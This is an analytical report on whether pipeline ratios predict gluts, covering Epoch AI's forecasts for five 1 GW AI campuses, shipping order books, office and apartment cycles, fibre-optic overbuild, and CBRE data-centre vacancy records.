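On 4 November 2025 Epoch AI named five American campuses and the month in 2026 when each would probably reach 1 GW of facility power. The table uses Epoch AI's own later estimate of facility power for Abilene. For the other four, it multiplies Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power by the default peak PUE, 1.2 or 1.4, from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

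| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Later IT-power estimate | Facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 910 MW on 23 March | 1.1 GW | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 946 MW on 15 June | 1.3 GW | About three and a half months late |
| Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW at the end of November | 0.8 GW | Not reached |
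| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW at the end of November | 0.8 GW | Not reached |
| Abilene (Oracle and OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW around 1 November | 1.2 GW | About three months late, if the estimate is right |

None of the five reached 1 GW in the forecast month. Three had reached it by early November, and two were still short at the end of that month. All five forecasts were too early, even though they came from a careful group that used satellite images and permits and looked only two to eight months ahead.

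The error at Fayetteville was probably in the size as well as the date. Epoch AI had called the site a borderline case, and its data from about June 2026 list no further expansion after the 636 MW. Prometheus is still growing. The September data projected that it would have 854 MW of IT power, or just over 1 GW of facility power, in late January 2027, which would be eight months late.

The forecasts were more accurate on total capacity than on dates. At the end of July, when all five sites should have had at least 1 GW each, they had about 4.4 GW in total, at most 88% of what the forecasts implied. By the end of November the total had passed 5 GW, because Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had grown well beyond 1 GW.

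The scoring could be wrong, because Epoch AI's IT-power estimates are uncertain enough that Fayetteville and Prometheus could already have reached 1 GW, and New Carlisle could have been below it in March. Epoch AI is also the source of both the forecasts and the results. Cleanview provides some outside support. In its own satellite analysis, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, and its *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1.3 GW of generating capacity at Colossus 2, enough to supply a 1 GW campus.

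Epoch AI's dates kept moving in both directions in 2026. Between the June and September versions of its data, the next expansion at Google's New Albany site moved earlier, from December to August. The first phase at Google's Goodnight site in Texas moved later, from June to December. New Carlisle's step to 1,037 MW moved from 21 June to 19 October, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now lists it as operational. Given shifts this large in one summer, a date for one site is better read as a range of several months.

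### Realisation rates by stage

No study has followed a large group of data centres from announcement to opening, so a forecaster has to combine rates from different lists of projects. The evidence suggests that about 50 to 90% of capacity that is under construction and due within a year will open on time. The high end applies to sites where visible progress is consistent with the planned opening date. These rates cover only listed projects. In SynMax's test, unlisted projects added capacity equal to almost half the total planned on the list.

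| Stage or type of list | Share open on time | Evidence and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, no site work, due within a year | Near zero | Typical build times of 12 to 18 months; Knuhtsen and colleagues give examples but no full count |
| Announced in the United States, any date | About half ever built | Zou and Taylor cite their firm's own analysis, a forecast rather than an outcome |
| Texas grid requests backed by a utility executive, due in 2024 | 55% | ERCOT's count in February 2025, so some projects had over a year of extra time; covers all large users |
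| Large projects due in 2025 | 64–74% of projects | Sightline's count of 110 projects, reported by Semafor; the share of capacity may differ |
| Mixed list, due within ten months | 50% of capacity | SynMax's 168 projects; the seller's own test |
| Same list, date flagged as too early | About 30% of capacity | SynMax's broadest flagged group, 7.5 GW |
| Same list, date not flagged | About 90% of capacity (80–100%) | Calculated from SynMax's rounded totals |
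| Very large AI campuses under construction | None of 5 on time; at most 88% of capacity by the last forecast month | Epoch AI's forecasts, scored against its later data |
| European colocation due in 2026 | About 95% of capacity | CBRE's midyear revision, before the year's results were known |

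## Have such ratios predicted gluts in other industries?

A forecaster who knows how much capacity will open still has to predict whether customers will want it. Cargo ships and office buildings also take years to build, and both have gone through several gluts. Their order and construction records go back much further than those for AI data centres.

### Why builders overshoot

A new cargo ship arrives 18 to 36 months after it is ordered. When trade surges, the fleet can hardly grow for the first year or two, so ship rents rise. High rents lead many owners to order at once, and the new ships arrive together, sometimes after the surge has passed.

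The simplest account of this pattern is the cobweb model, which economists developed in the 1930s. Its name comes from the zigzag that prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand graph. In a hypothetical market, 100 ships each rent for $10,000 a day. Every extra ship lowers the daily rent by $100, and every extra $1,000 of daily rent makes owners want eight more ships.

1. A temporary surge in demand raises the rent to $15,000.
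2. Owners assume this rent will last and order 40 ships.
3. The surge ends, the 40 ships arrive, and the rent falls to $6,000.
4. Owners assume the low rent will last and scrap ships until 68 remain. The rent rises to $13,200.

Each swing in the rent is 80% as large as the one before, so this market gradually settles. If owners wanted 12 more ships for every extra $1,000, each swing would be 20% larger than the last.

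A high ratio of orders to existing ships is a sign of a coming glut only if builders tend to misjudge demand or how much others will build. In this example, the ratio is 0.4 just before the rent collapses. If the surge in demand had been permanent, the ratio would have been the same, but the 40 new ships would only have lowered the rent from $15,000 to $11,000, still above its original level.

Real shipowners do look ahead. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) model owners who anticipate the future but make two errors. They overestimate how long a jump in demand will last, and they underestimate how much their rivals will build. Psychologists have observed the second error, known as competition neglect, in laboratory experiments. Each firm works out its best response to good news but forgets that its rivals have heard it too. The cobweb model is the extreme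 case, in which owners ignore their rivals' building completely.

Greenwood and Hanson estimated the size of both errors from the history of ship rents, prices and investment. About 68% of a jump in demand remains after a year, but owners behave as if 80% will. The gap is wider when ships take longer to build. After three years, 31% of the jump remains, while owners would expect 51%. Owners also seem to foresee only about half of their competitors' investment, expecting 10 new ships when 20 are coming. The model reproduces the swings in the data only when it includes both errors. Owners' expectations are inferred from their behaviour, because nobody surveyed their beliefs at the time.

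### Ships on order

Dry bulk ships carry cargoes such as iron ore, coal and grain. Since 1996 the ship broker Clarkson has published a monthly order book, which lists the ships that owners have ordered but not yet received. Dividing the order book by the existing fleet gives shipping's version of a pipeline ratio. The order book includes ships on which work hasn't started, so it is broader than capacity under construction. But owners rarely cancel, so a ship on order is much more likely to be delivered than an announced data centre is to be built.

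Orders for new dry bulk ships rose from less than 10% of the fleet in December 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008. The average for 1996 to 2010 was 27%. Between those dates in 2001 and 2008, Chinese demand for iron ore set off the largest boom in decades. The daily rent of a mid-sized ship rose from $5,325 in 2001 to $61,000 in December 2007, and the price of a five-year-old one rose from $14 million to $89 million. By 2011 both had nearly returned to their 2001 levels.

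Greenwood and Hanson tested whether orders predicted the return from buying a used ship, renting it out and later selling it. They measured returns in excess of those on safe government bonds. An increase of one standard deviation in the past year's net orders, equal to about 10% of the fleet, was followed by returns 11.2 percentage points lower over the next year and 15.2 points lower over two years. The average excess return was 6% a year, so a rise of that size was enough to make the expected return lower than the return on bonds.

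High rents encourage orders, so the order book might add no information beyond rents. Greenwood and Hanson checked this by using current earnings and investment together to predict returns, and found that each improved the prediction. Their data for this test went back to 1976, before the order-book data began, so they used the next year's deliveries as a stand-in for orders. An investor at the time couldn't have known those deliveries exactly, but with few cancellations could have estimated them well from the order book.

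The fifteen years of order data contain only seven separate two-year periods and one enormous boom. Net orders had a correlation of −0.35 with returns over the following two years, so they accounted for about an eighth of the variation in returns. Low returns also don't necessarily mean idle capacity, because an owner who buys at the top of the market can lose money even if every ship has work.

Earlier cycles offer some support for the mechanism. In 1983 many owners ordered ships because they expected trade to recover. It did in 1984, but so many new ships arrived that rents barely rose. The owners had predicted demand correctly but hadn't accounted for one another's orders. Around 1990, by contrast, high rents didn't lead to heavy ordering, and the next downturn was mild. Strong earnings from 1993 to 1995 then set off a wave of orders, and the market slumped as the ships arrived in 1996.

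### What happened to the fleet after 2008

Fleet growth tests the order book more directly than investors' returns do. *The Economic Crisis of 2008 and World Shipping* (Haralambides and Thanopoulou, 2014) reports that orders for ships of all kinds reached 537 million tonnes of carrying capacity in 2008, or 48% of the world fleet. World trade shrank soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, but shipyards still delivered most of the orders. Over the next four years the fleet grew by 36% and demand for shipping by only 9%.

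The order book had therefore been a good forecast of supply. It had also pointed to a glut, because demand per unit of capacity fell by a fifth (1.09 / 1.36 = 0.80). Owners can also slow their ships to save fuel, so a surplus of that size didn't leave a fifth of all ships empty.

In 2008, orders for dry bulk ships equalled 75% of the existing fleet, which looks extreme compared with the steady-state ratio, the ratio for an industry that keeps growing at its present rate. With build times of 1.5 to 3 years, a steady-state ratio of 75% would require the fleet to grow by about 20 to 45% a year. It had grown by roughly 5% a year since 1976, which requires orders of about 8 to 16% of the fleet, plus some more to replace old ships. To employ every ship on order, trade would have had to grow several times faster than the fleet's long-run rate.

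The financial crisis still explains part of the glut. If demand had grown by 5% a year after 2008, it would have risen by 22% in four years. The fleet grew by 36%, so about a tenth of capacity would have been surplus instead of a fifth. By this rough estimate, over-ordering alone would have caused half of the surplus.

A forecaster also needs to choose the right historical average. Haralambides and Thanopoulou find that the 2008 ratio for dry bulk ships was more than six times the average for 1980 to 2006, which implies an average of around 12%. The average for 1996 to 2010 is 27%, more than twice as high, because it includes the boom. A forecaster in 2008 could have used only the lower average.

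The ratio was much less useful for timing. For dry bulk ships it had reached double digits by 2004. In 2005 *The Economist* warned that many new ships were arriving just as trade might be slowing, but rents were still extremely high in December 2007. The danger was real, but an owner who sold ships because of that warning would have missed some of the most profitable years in the industry's history. Haralambides and Thanopoulou had each published warnings by the summer of 2008, only months before the crash, and made their full case for the order book as a warning sign afterwards.

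Tanker orders passed 88% of the fleet in 1974, shortly after the first oil shock, and a long slump followed. As in 2008, demand collapsed as the new ships arrived, so neither case shows the effect of ordering alone. No single threshold fits every cycle. Dry bulk orders were a far smaller share of the fleet before the slump of the late 1990s than in 2008.

### A later study disputes the shipping result

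With ten more years of data, the link between orders and returns looks weaker. *Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023) repeated the test on data up to 2020, measuring investment as net orders minus scrapped ships. Investment predicted returns over two years (p = 0.046), but not over one or three, and it explained about 3% of the variation in two-year returns. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no relationship, so one result just under 5% among three tests is weak evidence.

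The extra decade is only one reason for the difference. Doshchyn also corrected for changes over time in the size of ship that Clarkson's prices refer to, and used a stricter statistical test that allowed more carefully for overlap in the data. Two-year returns measured from January and from February share 23 months, so hundreds of monthly observations contain far less information than the same number of independent ones.

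Doshchyn then separated recessions from other periods and found that ship prices, earnings and investment predicted returns only in recessions. The proposed explanation is that cash is short in a slump, so some owners have to sell ships below their long-run value and few competitors can afford to buy them. Owners also order few new ships, and anyone with the cash to buy during the slump earns high returns later. If so, low orders can signal a recovery, but a pipeline ratio would be useless as a warning of gluts because high orders in good times don't predict a bust.

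The evidence for this split is stronger for prices and earnings than for investment. For investment, chance could easily explain the difference between recessions and other times over one year (p = 0.23) and two years (p = 0.60). Doshchyn's main indicator also counts 45% of the months in the sample as recessions, including some with very high ship prices, so a few of the "recession" observations may come from booms that were about to end. Doshchyn still found that returns were predictable only in downturns under several narrower definitions, including one that kept only the recession months with below-average ship prices.

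Both studies use the same short order-book series, and ten more years of data added no boom comparable to that of 2008, so it is still unclear whether investors can use the order book as a warning. Its record in predicting oversupply is a separate question, because Doshchyn tested returns and didn't examine whether the fleet outgrew trade.

### Offices

American offices went through a similar glut in the 1980s. According to data in a Boston Fed article, office space in US metropolitan areas grew by 95% between 1980 and 1992 while office employment rose by only about 40%, so space per worker increased by nearly two-fifths. Some of that growth made up for how little developers had built in the 1970s, but a severe bust followed. It began while the economy was still growing. Schnure (2017), an economist at a trade group for property investors, notes that commercial construction fell by 17% between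 1985 and 1987.

In the middle of this episode, Wheaton (1987) forecast in *The Cyclic Behavior of the National Office Market* that the surplus would disappear more slowly than earlier ones. He had found a recurring cycle of 10 to 12 years in office construction and vacancy since the Second World War. The worst of the bust came in 1989 to 1992, so the forecast seems to have been right. But Wheaton used a full model of supply and demand, so its success can't be credited to construction figures alone.

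Dublin's office developers behaved much as the cobweb model predicts. *An Empirical Analysis of Development Cycles in the Dublin Office Market 1976-2007* (McCartney, 2008) found that they started buildings in response to rising rents and new lettings. The buildings opened about 18 months later, and the market occasionally overshot.

Construction can overshoot without causing most changes in vacancy. *The Volatility of Real Estate Markets* (Wheaton, 2015) treats the change in the vacancy rate as supply growth minus demand growth, and divides the variation in that change between the two for about 50 US cities from 1988 to 2010. Supply accounted for only 9% of the variation in offices and 22% in hotels. For apartments and industrial buildings its contribution was negative, meaning that new buildings tended to open when tenants wanted them and so made vacancy steadier.

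Cities vary widely around these averages. In ten office markets, including San Francisco and Boston, supply contributed 40% or more. The period begins in 1988, so it leaves out most of the 1980s building boom, the best-known case of overbuilding. Still, in the typical office market most of the swings came from demand, and a list of construction sites contains little information about demand.

Wheaton suggests, but does not test, that industrial buildings fare better because developers often build them for a particular user. Developers more often start building offices speculatively, before any tenant has signed.

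### Does the pipeline improve vacancy forecasts?

*Forecasting Office Vacancy Using Employment Indicators* (Sibuea and Marpaung, 2026) modelled the vacancy rate of Singapore's offices over 129 quarters from 1993 to 2025, using the rate's own past values, economic growth, office employment and the change in the amount of space in the pipeline. The past values mattered most. A growing pipeline went with lower vacancy, the opposite of what a glut indicator should show, but the difference was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation went with a vacancy rate about 0.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average rate of 12%.

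Sibuea and Marpaung think the sign is negative because developers start projects when the market is strong. It could also be negative because a building leaves the pipeline when it opens and adds empty space to the market, so the pipeline shrinks in the same quarter that vacancy rises.

In either case, the study doesn't test whether the pipeline predicts vacancy once the projects open, which is what a forecaster most wants to know. It compares vacancy with the change in the pipeline in the same quarter, years before those projects would open. Sibuea and Marpaung also compared forecasts with and without employment, and leaving employment out gave slightly smaller errors one quarter and four quarters ahead. Both versions included the pipeline, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pipeline helped.

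Employment did better in an older American study. Gallagher and Wood's *Fear of Overbuilding in the Office Sector* (1999) compared three ways of assessing the risk of overbuilding in individual cities, using data from 1977 to 1997. One of the two most practical was base employment, meaning jobs in the industries that drive a city's economy. The risk varied greatly between cities, which is a reason to be careful with national ratios.

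The evidence that supply predicts vacancy is better for American apartments. *Multifamily Housing Supply and Rents* (O'Trakoun, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, uses a model that forecasts rents, vacancy and the growth in completed apartments from the past five quarters of all three. When the model accounted for past rents and vacancy, completions had no statistically significant effect on rents, but they did affect vacancy and could influence rents that way. So a forecaster who already knows the vacancy rate may learn little more about rents from completions, but can use them to predict the next change in vacancy.

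The same effect is easy to miss when comparing cities, because builders go where demand is strong. *Is Supply the Answer to Alleviating Housing Affordability*, from the apartment-industry trade body NMHC, compared 150 US metropolitan areas. Rents grew more slowly where tenants were taking up many new apartments, but those places were also building more. After allowing for construction, each extra percentage point of this take-up, known as absorption, went with rent growth about 0.6 points faster. A test that includes the pipeline but not demand could therefore be misleading in either direction.

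The recent apartment boom also shows that even a small ratio can be dangerous. *The Pullback in Apartment Construction Becomes More Pronounced* (Willett, 2025) reports that apartments under construction peaked at 5.8% of the existing stock in early 2023 and fell to 2.9% by spring 2025. If building takes two years, a ratio of 5.8% means the stock grows by less than 3% a year, yet this was enough to cause what analysts called a supply shock. GlobeSt's *Apartment Supply Shock Recedes but Recovery Still a Long Grind* (2026) explains that annual deliveries of 2% of the stock are ordinary nationally but heavy for cities that usually add 1.2 to 1.5%.

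Knowing when supply would slow wasn't enough to predict when the market would recover. In May 2024, O'Trakoun's model predicted that falling completions would help raise annual rent growth to 5.4% by the third quarter of 2026. In March 2026, GlobeSt reported that construction was returning to normal but leasing had yet to recover.

China's office market shows that a huge pipeline can also result from a glut. Oxford Economics (2024) counted more than 300 million square metres of offices under construction or on hold, equal to ten years of average supply. Every major city already had a vacancy rate above 20%. Some of this space is still in the pipeline only because developers stopped work on it.

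### Fibre-optic cable after 2000

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a closer technological parallel to AI. Several American carriers built national networks at the same time and laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Estimates from the early 2000s commonly put the share of this fibre in use below 5%. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and both Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

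Builders had greatly overestimated demand. People in the industry often claimed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but for most of the period it doubled about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. New equipment also allowed each strand of fibre to carry many signals at once on different colours of light, so capacity grew much faster than the mileage of fibre.

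A ratio of planned to existing miles would have left out that second source of supply, just as a ratio in gigawatts leaves out improvements in chips. The share of fibre in use exaggerates the glut, however. Extra strands cost little compared with digging the trench, so a sensible builder lays many more than it needs at first. The fall in prices and the bankruptcies are stronger evidence of overcapacity than the unused strands.

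### How data centres differ

The average shipping company has about five ships, and none owns more than a few percent of the fleet. The world had 8,868 dry bulk ships in 2011, so when an owner of five added a ship and lowered rents for everyone, it bore about 0.06% of the loss. Hyperscalers, by contrast, own about half of North America's data-centre capacity. A company with a fifth of the market would bear a fifth of the loss, which gives it a reason to build less. It can also follow the spending plans of its few large rivals more easily than a shipowner can follow those of hundreds of competitors.

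Having few buyers can also make a glut more likely. One company's mistake can involve several gigawatts, and there are few other companies whose decisions could offset it. A company might also expect low returns and build anyway, because it fears falling behind in AI more than wasting money. In that case the industry could overbuild even if no company underestimated how much its rivals would build.

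A surplus disappears sooner when demand grows quickly. After 2008 the world had about 25% more shipping capacity than it needed. Demand had grown by 2.2% a year since the crisis, and at that rate it would take ten years to absorb the surplus even if nobody built another ship. If demand for data centres grew by 34% a year, the recent growth rate of supply in CBRE's main North American markets, a 25% surplus would last about nine months, again assuming no new building.

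But an industry that needs fast growth is in more danger if growth stops, even if its ratio is normal for that rate of growth. In those same markets, capacity under construction was 69% of existing capacity in mid-2026. If all of it opened and demand stayed flat, vacancy would rise from 1.4% to about 42%. A shipping fleet with orders at its long-run steady-state level of 8 to 16% would have a surplus of only 7 to 14% if demand stayed flat.

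Ships also last much longer than chips. A dry bulk ship lasts about 25 years, so about 4% of the fleet wears out each year. Companies usually write off AI servers within about six years, so a surplus of chips would shrink by roughly a sixth each year if orders stopped. Data-centre buildings and grid connections last much longer than servers, so a surplus of those could persist, as it has in offices. The short life of chips also makes a temporary glut more costly for their owners, because two years of low prices take up a third of a server's working life but only 8% of a ship's.

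## Has the ratio predicted gluts or shortages of data-centre space?

Data centres have been through fewer cycles than ships or offices. The best public series comes from CBRE's reports on colocation in the main US markets, which go back to at least 2016. In that series, the ratio of capacity under construction to existing capacity (U/K) has helped a little in forecasting supply and hardly at all in forecasting vacancy. The ratio peaked at the end of 2024, and the market then tightened further.

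### CBRE's main markets since 2017

| Date | Existing (MW) | Under construction (MW) | U/K | Vacancy then | 12 months later | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-2017 | 1,834 | 228 | 0.12 | about 9.5% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| End-2018 | 2,157 | 502 | 0.23 | 8.9% | about 10.8% | 10.3% |
| Mid-2019 | 2,382 | 412 | 0.17 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| End-2019 | about 2,650 | 283 | 0.11 | about 10.8% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
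| Mid-2020 | about 2,780 | 373 | 0.13 | 10.3% | 10.3% | 7.2% |
| End-2020 | about 2,870 | 457 | 0.16 | 8.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Mid-2021 | 3,084 | 528 | 0.17 | 10.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| End-2021 | 3,358 | 728 | 0.22 | 7.2% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Mid-2022 | 3,711 | 1,602 | 0.43 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| End-2022 | 3,929 | 1,840 | 0.47 | 3.2% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Mid-2023 | 4,589 | 2,288 | 0.50 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
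| End-2023 | 5,174 | 3,078 | 0.59 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Mid-2024 | 5,689 | 3,872 | 0.68 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| End-2024 | 6,923 | 6,350 | 0.92 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2025 | 8,155 | 5,243 | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.4% | – |
| End-2025 | 9,432 | 5,994 | 0.64 | 1.4% | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 10,903 | 7,481 | 0.69 | 1.4% | – | – |

The totals for 2017 to mid-2019 are sums of the seven markets in CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends Report H2 2018* (2019) and *North American Data Center Report H1 2019* (2019). Several figures for 2020 and 2021 come from trade-press summaries by IREI, World Property Journal and others. A few entries are estimates, including the vacancy rate for the end of 2019. The markets had 193 MW empty at the end of 2018. Commercial Property Executive's *North American Data Centers Still Thriving* reports that they gained 489 MW in 2019 and tenants took up 396 MW, which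 leaves 285 MW empty, or 10.8%. The same arithmetic gives 10.1% for mid-2020, close to the 10.3% in Mission Critical's *CBRE Releases Its H1 2020 Report*.

Fifteen of these dates have a vacancy figure for a year later. Vacancy had fallen by then in 12 cases, risen in two and stayed the same in one. In mid-2022, U/K doubled in six months to 0.43. A forecaster who read a high ratio as a sign of a coming glut would have predicted one then, but vacancy has stayed below 4% since.

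The false signal was largest at the end of 2024. Capacity under construction had doubled in a year, to 6,350 MW, and U/K reached 0.92. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2024* (2025) attributed the surge partly to strong demand and partly to longer construction times. Over the next year, vacancy fell from 1.9% to 1.4%.

Low ratios didn't reliably precede shortages either. U/K was 0.17 in both mid-2019 and mid-2021, and vacancy was similar, at 11.2% and 10.3%. After mid-2019, supply grew by 17% and occupied capacity by about 18%, and vacancy fell by less than a percentage point. After mid-2021, supply grew by 20%, but occupied capacity grew by 29% as large cloud companies leased far more space, and vacancy fell to 3.8%.

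The ratio came closest to working in 2019. It had nearly doubled during 2018, to 0.23, and vacancy rose from 8.9% to 11.2% in the next six months. CBRE wondered in its mid-2019 report whether cloud companies would absorb so much new supply, and average asking rents slipped that year. Builders then cut back to only 283 MW under construction by the end of 2019, and a year later vacancy was down to 8.5%. The glut was small, but events happened in the order they should if the ratio is a useful indicator.

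### Did the ratio at least predict supply?

Forecasting how much capacity will open is an easier test than forecasting the balance between supply and demand. One simple method assumes that the ratio of a year's additions to the capacity under construction at its start will be the same as in the previous year. In 2018, the markets added 322 MW, which was 1.41 times the capacity under construction at the start of the year. At the end of 2018, 502 MW was under construction, so the method forecasts additions of about 710 MW for 2019. The benchmark for this method is a forecast that repeats the previous year's percentage growth.

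| Forecast for the end of | Actual (MW) | Error when extending past growth | Error when using capacity under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 2,650 | −4% | +8% |
| 2020 | about 2,870 | +13% | +2% |
| 2021 | 3,358 | −7% | −4% |
| 2022 | 3,929 | 0% | +5% |
| 2023 | 5,174 | −7% | +11% |
| 2024 | 6,923 | −6% | −3% |
| 2025 | 9,432 | −2% | +12% |

The construction method was better in three years out of seven, and its average error was slightly larger, 6.3% against 5.6%. It was most useful for 2020, because the drop in construction during 2019 correctly pointed to a slowdown that a forecast based on past growth would have missed. It did worst for 2025, when the record amount under construction pointed to a surge in openings but supply grew by 36%, hardly more than the 34% of the year before.

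Averaging the two forecasts for each year cuts the typical error to about 4%, which suggests that capacity under construction contains some information that past growth lacks. But seven years is a small sample, and two of the totals are estimates.

The capacity added over a year has also fallen relative to what was under construction at the start of that year. It was usually between 80 and 140% until 2021, and has been about 40 to 65% since mid-2022. U/K rose from 0.22 at the end of 2021 to 0.43 six months later, but supply in the same seven markets grew by 17% in the year after each date. Much of the rise in the ratio since 2021 therefore reflects slower building. A forecaster who compares today's ratio with the 2019 ratio without allowing for this will expect far too much new capacity.

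### What full buildings hide

CBRE's record is weak evidence for or against the ratio as a predictor. It covers one enormous boom and no bust, so it can't show what a high ratio looks like before demand collapses. The 15 comparisons also overlap, so they amount to only about eight independent years.

A more serious problem is that take-up can understate demand when markets are full, because tenants can't take more space in a year than was empty at the start plus whatever opens. In 2019 that maximum was about 680 MW, and tenants took 58% of it. They could have taken much more, so take-up that year was some guide to how much they wanted. The share rose to 67% in 2021, 85% in 2022 and 93% in 2024.

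The ratio reached 95% in 2025. CBRE reports record absorption of 2,498 MW that year, and the markets had only about 2,640 MW to offer.

A hidden queue of tenants can also mask overbuilding for a while. Suppose a market has 10 GW, all of it leased, and would-be tenants are waiting for another 2 GW. If builders then add 3 GW while demand grows by 1 GW, the queue disappears but every hall is still full. If the same happened the next year, 2 GW would stand empty. The large pipeline of 2024 may have shortened the queue in this way, but vacancy figures can't show whether it did.

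CBRE has also changed the series. It added Hillsboro, Oregon, to its primary markets in 2023. The mid-2023 figures by market in McMorrow Reports give a U/K of 0.50 with Hillsboro and 0.47 without it. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2023* (2024) gave 3,078 MW under construction at the end of 2023, but CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* (2025) gives 3,245 MW for the same date, which raises the ratio from 0.59 to 0.63. The later report also revised existing capacity and absorption. These changes are small compared with the ratio's rise from about 0.1 to 0.9, but large enough to distort comparisons between consecutive half-years.

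### Northern Virginia, Atlanta and Phoenix

Single markets give more observations, and some of them come from years when vacancy could still move in both directions.

| Market and date | U/K | Vacancy then | Vacancy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, end-2018 | 0.39 | 3.7% | 7.2% after 6 months, about 9.8% after 12 |
| Northern Virginia, mid-2021 | about 0.19 | 8.9% | 1.0% after 18 months |
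| Northern Virginia, mid-2025 | 0.60 | 0.7% | 0.2% after 12 months |
| Atlanta, end-2018 | 0.16 | 11.0% | 17.5% after 6 months |
| Atlanta, mid-2025 | 1.48 | 1.9% | 1.6% after 12 months |
| Phoenix, end-2018 | 0.34 | 7.8% | 12.1% after 6 months, 8.0% after 18 |
| Phoenix, mid-2020 | 0.12 | 8.0% | 7.8% after 24 months |

The ratio performed best in the first half of 2019. At the end of 2018, Northern Virginia, Phoenix and Atlanta had the highest ratios of CBRE's seven markets. Over the next six months they also had the three largest rises in vacancy, averaging 4.8 percentage points, compared with about half a point in the other four. CBRE noted that developers in Northern Virginia were building without tenants for the first time in five years. This fits the office studies, since overshooting is most likely when developers build speculatively.

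The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the amounts of space were small. Atlanta's vacancy rate rose by 6.5 points because empty space grew from 14 to 23 MW, an increase that a single building could account for today. Chicago's vacancy rate rose by 3.4 points as large customers went elsewhere, even though its ratio of 0.05 was one of the lowest.

Vacancy in Phoenix fell from 12.1% in mid-2019 to 8.0% a year later, even though the high starting vacancy and the 67 MW under construction, a U/K of 0.29, had given forecasters good reason to expect a worse glut. AZ Big Media's *Phoenix sees 8th most data center leasing in North America* reports that only 3.7 MW opened during that year. Capacity under construction had shrunk to 28 MW by the end of it, so most of the missing projects must have been shelved, reclassified or sold to users who would occupy them.

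In Atlanta, the ratio predicted the growth in supply well but was a poor guide to the balance between supply and demand. In mid-2024 Atlanta was the seventh-largest primary market, and Metro Atlanta CEO's *Atlanta’s Data Center Pipeline Hits Record High* (2024) reported that it would be second if everything under construction opened. Two years later it was second. According to GlobeSt's *US Data Center Capacity Reaches Record Levels But More Still Needed* (2025), the city had 1,892 MW under construction in mid-2025 and 1,279 MW in operation. Capacity then grew by 41% in a year, but vacancy fell slightly.

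An earlier Atlanta forecast based on announced projects took much longer to come true. At the end of 2018, CBRE calculated that the city's capacity would nearly triple from 127 MW if developers built everything they planned. Four and a half years later, it had only about doubled, to 271 MW.

The case weakens further across all eight markets over a longer period, because their ratios in mid-2023 had almost no relation to how fast they grew over the next three years. New York, with a ratio of 0.56, grew by 7%, from 178 to 190 MW, although 100 MW had been under construction. Phoenix, with a ratio of 0.45, nearly tripled its capacity. By mid-2026, New York also had the highest vacancy of the eight, 7.2% on CBRE's figures, while the four fastest-growing markets were all below 3%, so developers had mostly built where tenants wanted space.

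### Older gluts, and why they happened

CBRE's series does not go back far enough to cover the worst collapse in the industry's history, which came after 2000. Web-hosting companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres for internet start-ups. Exodus Communications, the largest of them in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in September 2001, and Colo.com and Globix also failed. The British telecoms company Cable & Wireless bought most of Exodus's business, but its American arm went bankrupt in December 2003. Savvis, another hosting company, bought that business in 2004 for $155 million, a tiny fraction of Exodus's peak value.

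A forecaster in 2000 had no national pipeline ratio comparable to CBRE's. Hosting companies did disclose their expansion plans to investors, so a forecaster could have added them up and seen that construction was far ahead of current use. But the total would have missed much of the later surplus, because many tenants were start-ups with little revenue, and when they failed, the existing space they had leased came back onto the market. The market took roughly five years to recover, until a new generation of internet companies needed space in the second half of the decade.

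Those companies then caused another local glut. CBRE's *Q2 2016 National Data Center Market Update* (2016) describes how social media firms leased large amounts of space in Silicon Valley in the late 2000s, then later cut back or moved elsewhere. Vacancy there was still 11.7% in mid-2015, but fell to 7.3% a year later as cloud companies leased the space. In New York and New Jersey, vacancy had reached nearly 30% in 2013 and was still 16.6% three years later because large customers had moved to cheaper regions. Counts of construction sites don't include departing tenants, so a pipeline ratio would have been little help in predicting either glut.

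Falling rents suggest a long soft market in the same decade. According to CBRE, rents were above $200 per kilowatt a month in 2011 and 2012. They had fallen to about $120 by the end of 2021 (CBRE, *North America Data Center Trends H2 2021*, 2022). Cheaper construction explains part of the fall, but CBRE also blamed fierce competition to fill buildings built before they had tenants. U/K was between 0.11 and 0.23 from 2017 to 2021, so the years with the most empty space in CBRE's series also had the lowest ratios.

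A local glut can occur even when space is scarce overall. In mid-2025, vacancy across primary markets was 1.6%, but a single operator's new building raised the rate in Houston to 19.7%, according to CBRE.

### China's idle AI data centres

China had a more recent glut, in AI computing. Local governments and private investors rushed to build AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that companies had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 had opened by the end of 2024. Chinese media estimated that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of 20 to 30% and plans for a state-run network to sell the surplus.

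These figures suggest a very high pipeline ratio. If 150 of 500 announced projects had opened, as many as 350 remained, more than twice the number of new centres in operation. But this comparison counts projects rather than megawatts, and it leaves out China's many older data centres. The figures also became available only when the glut was already visible.

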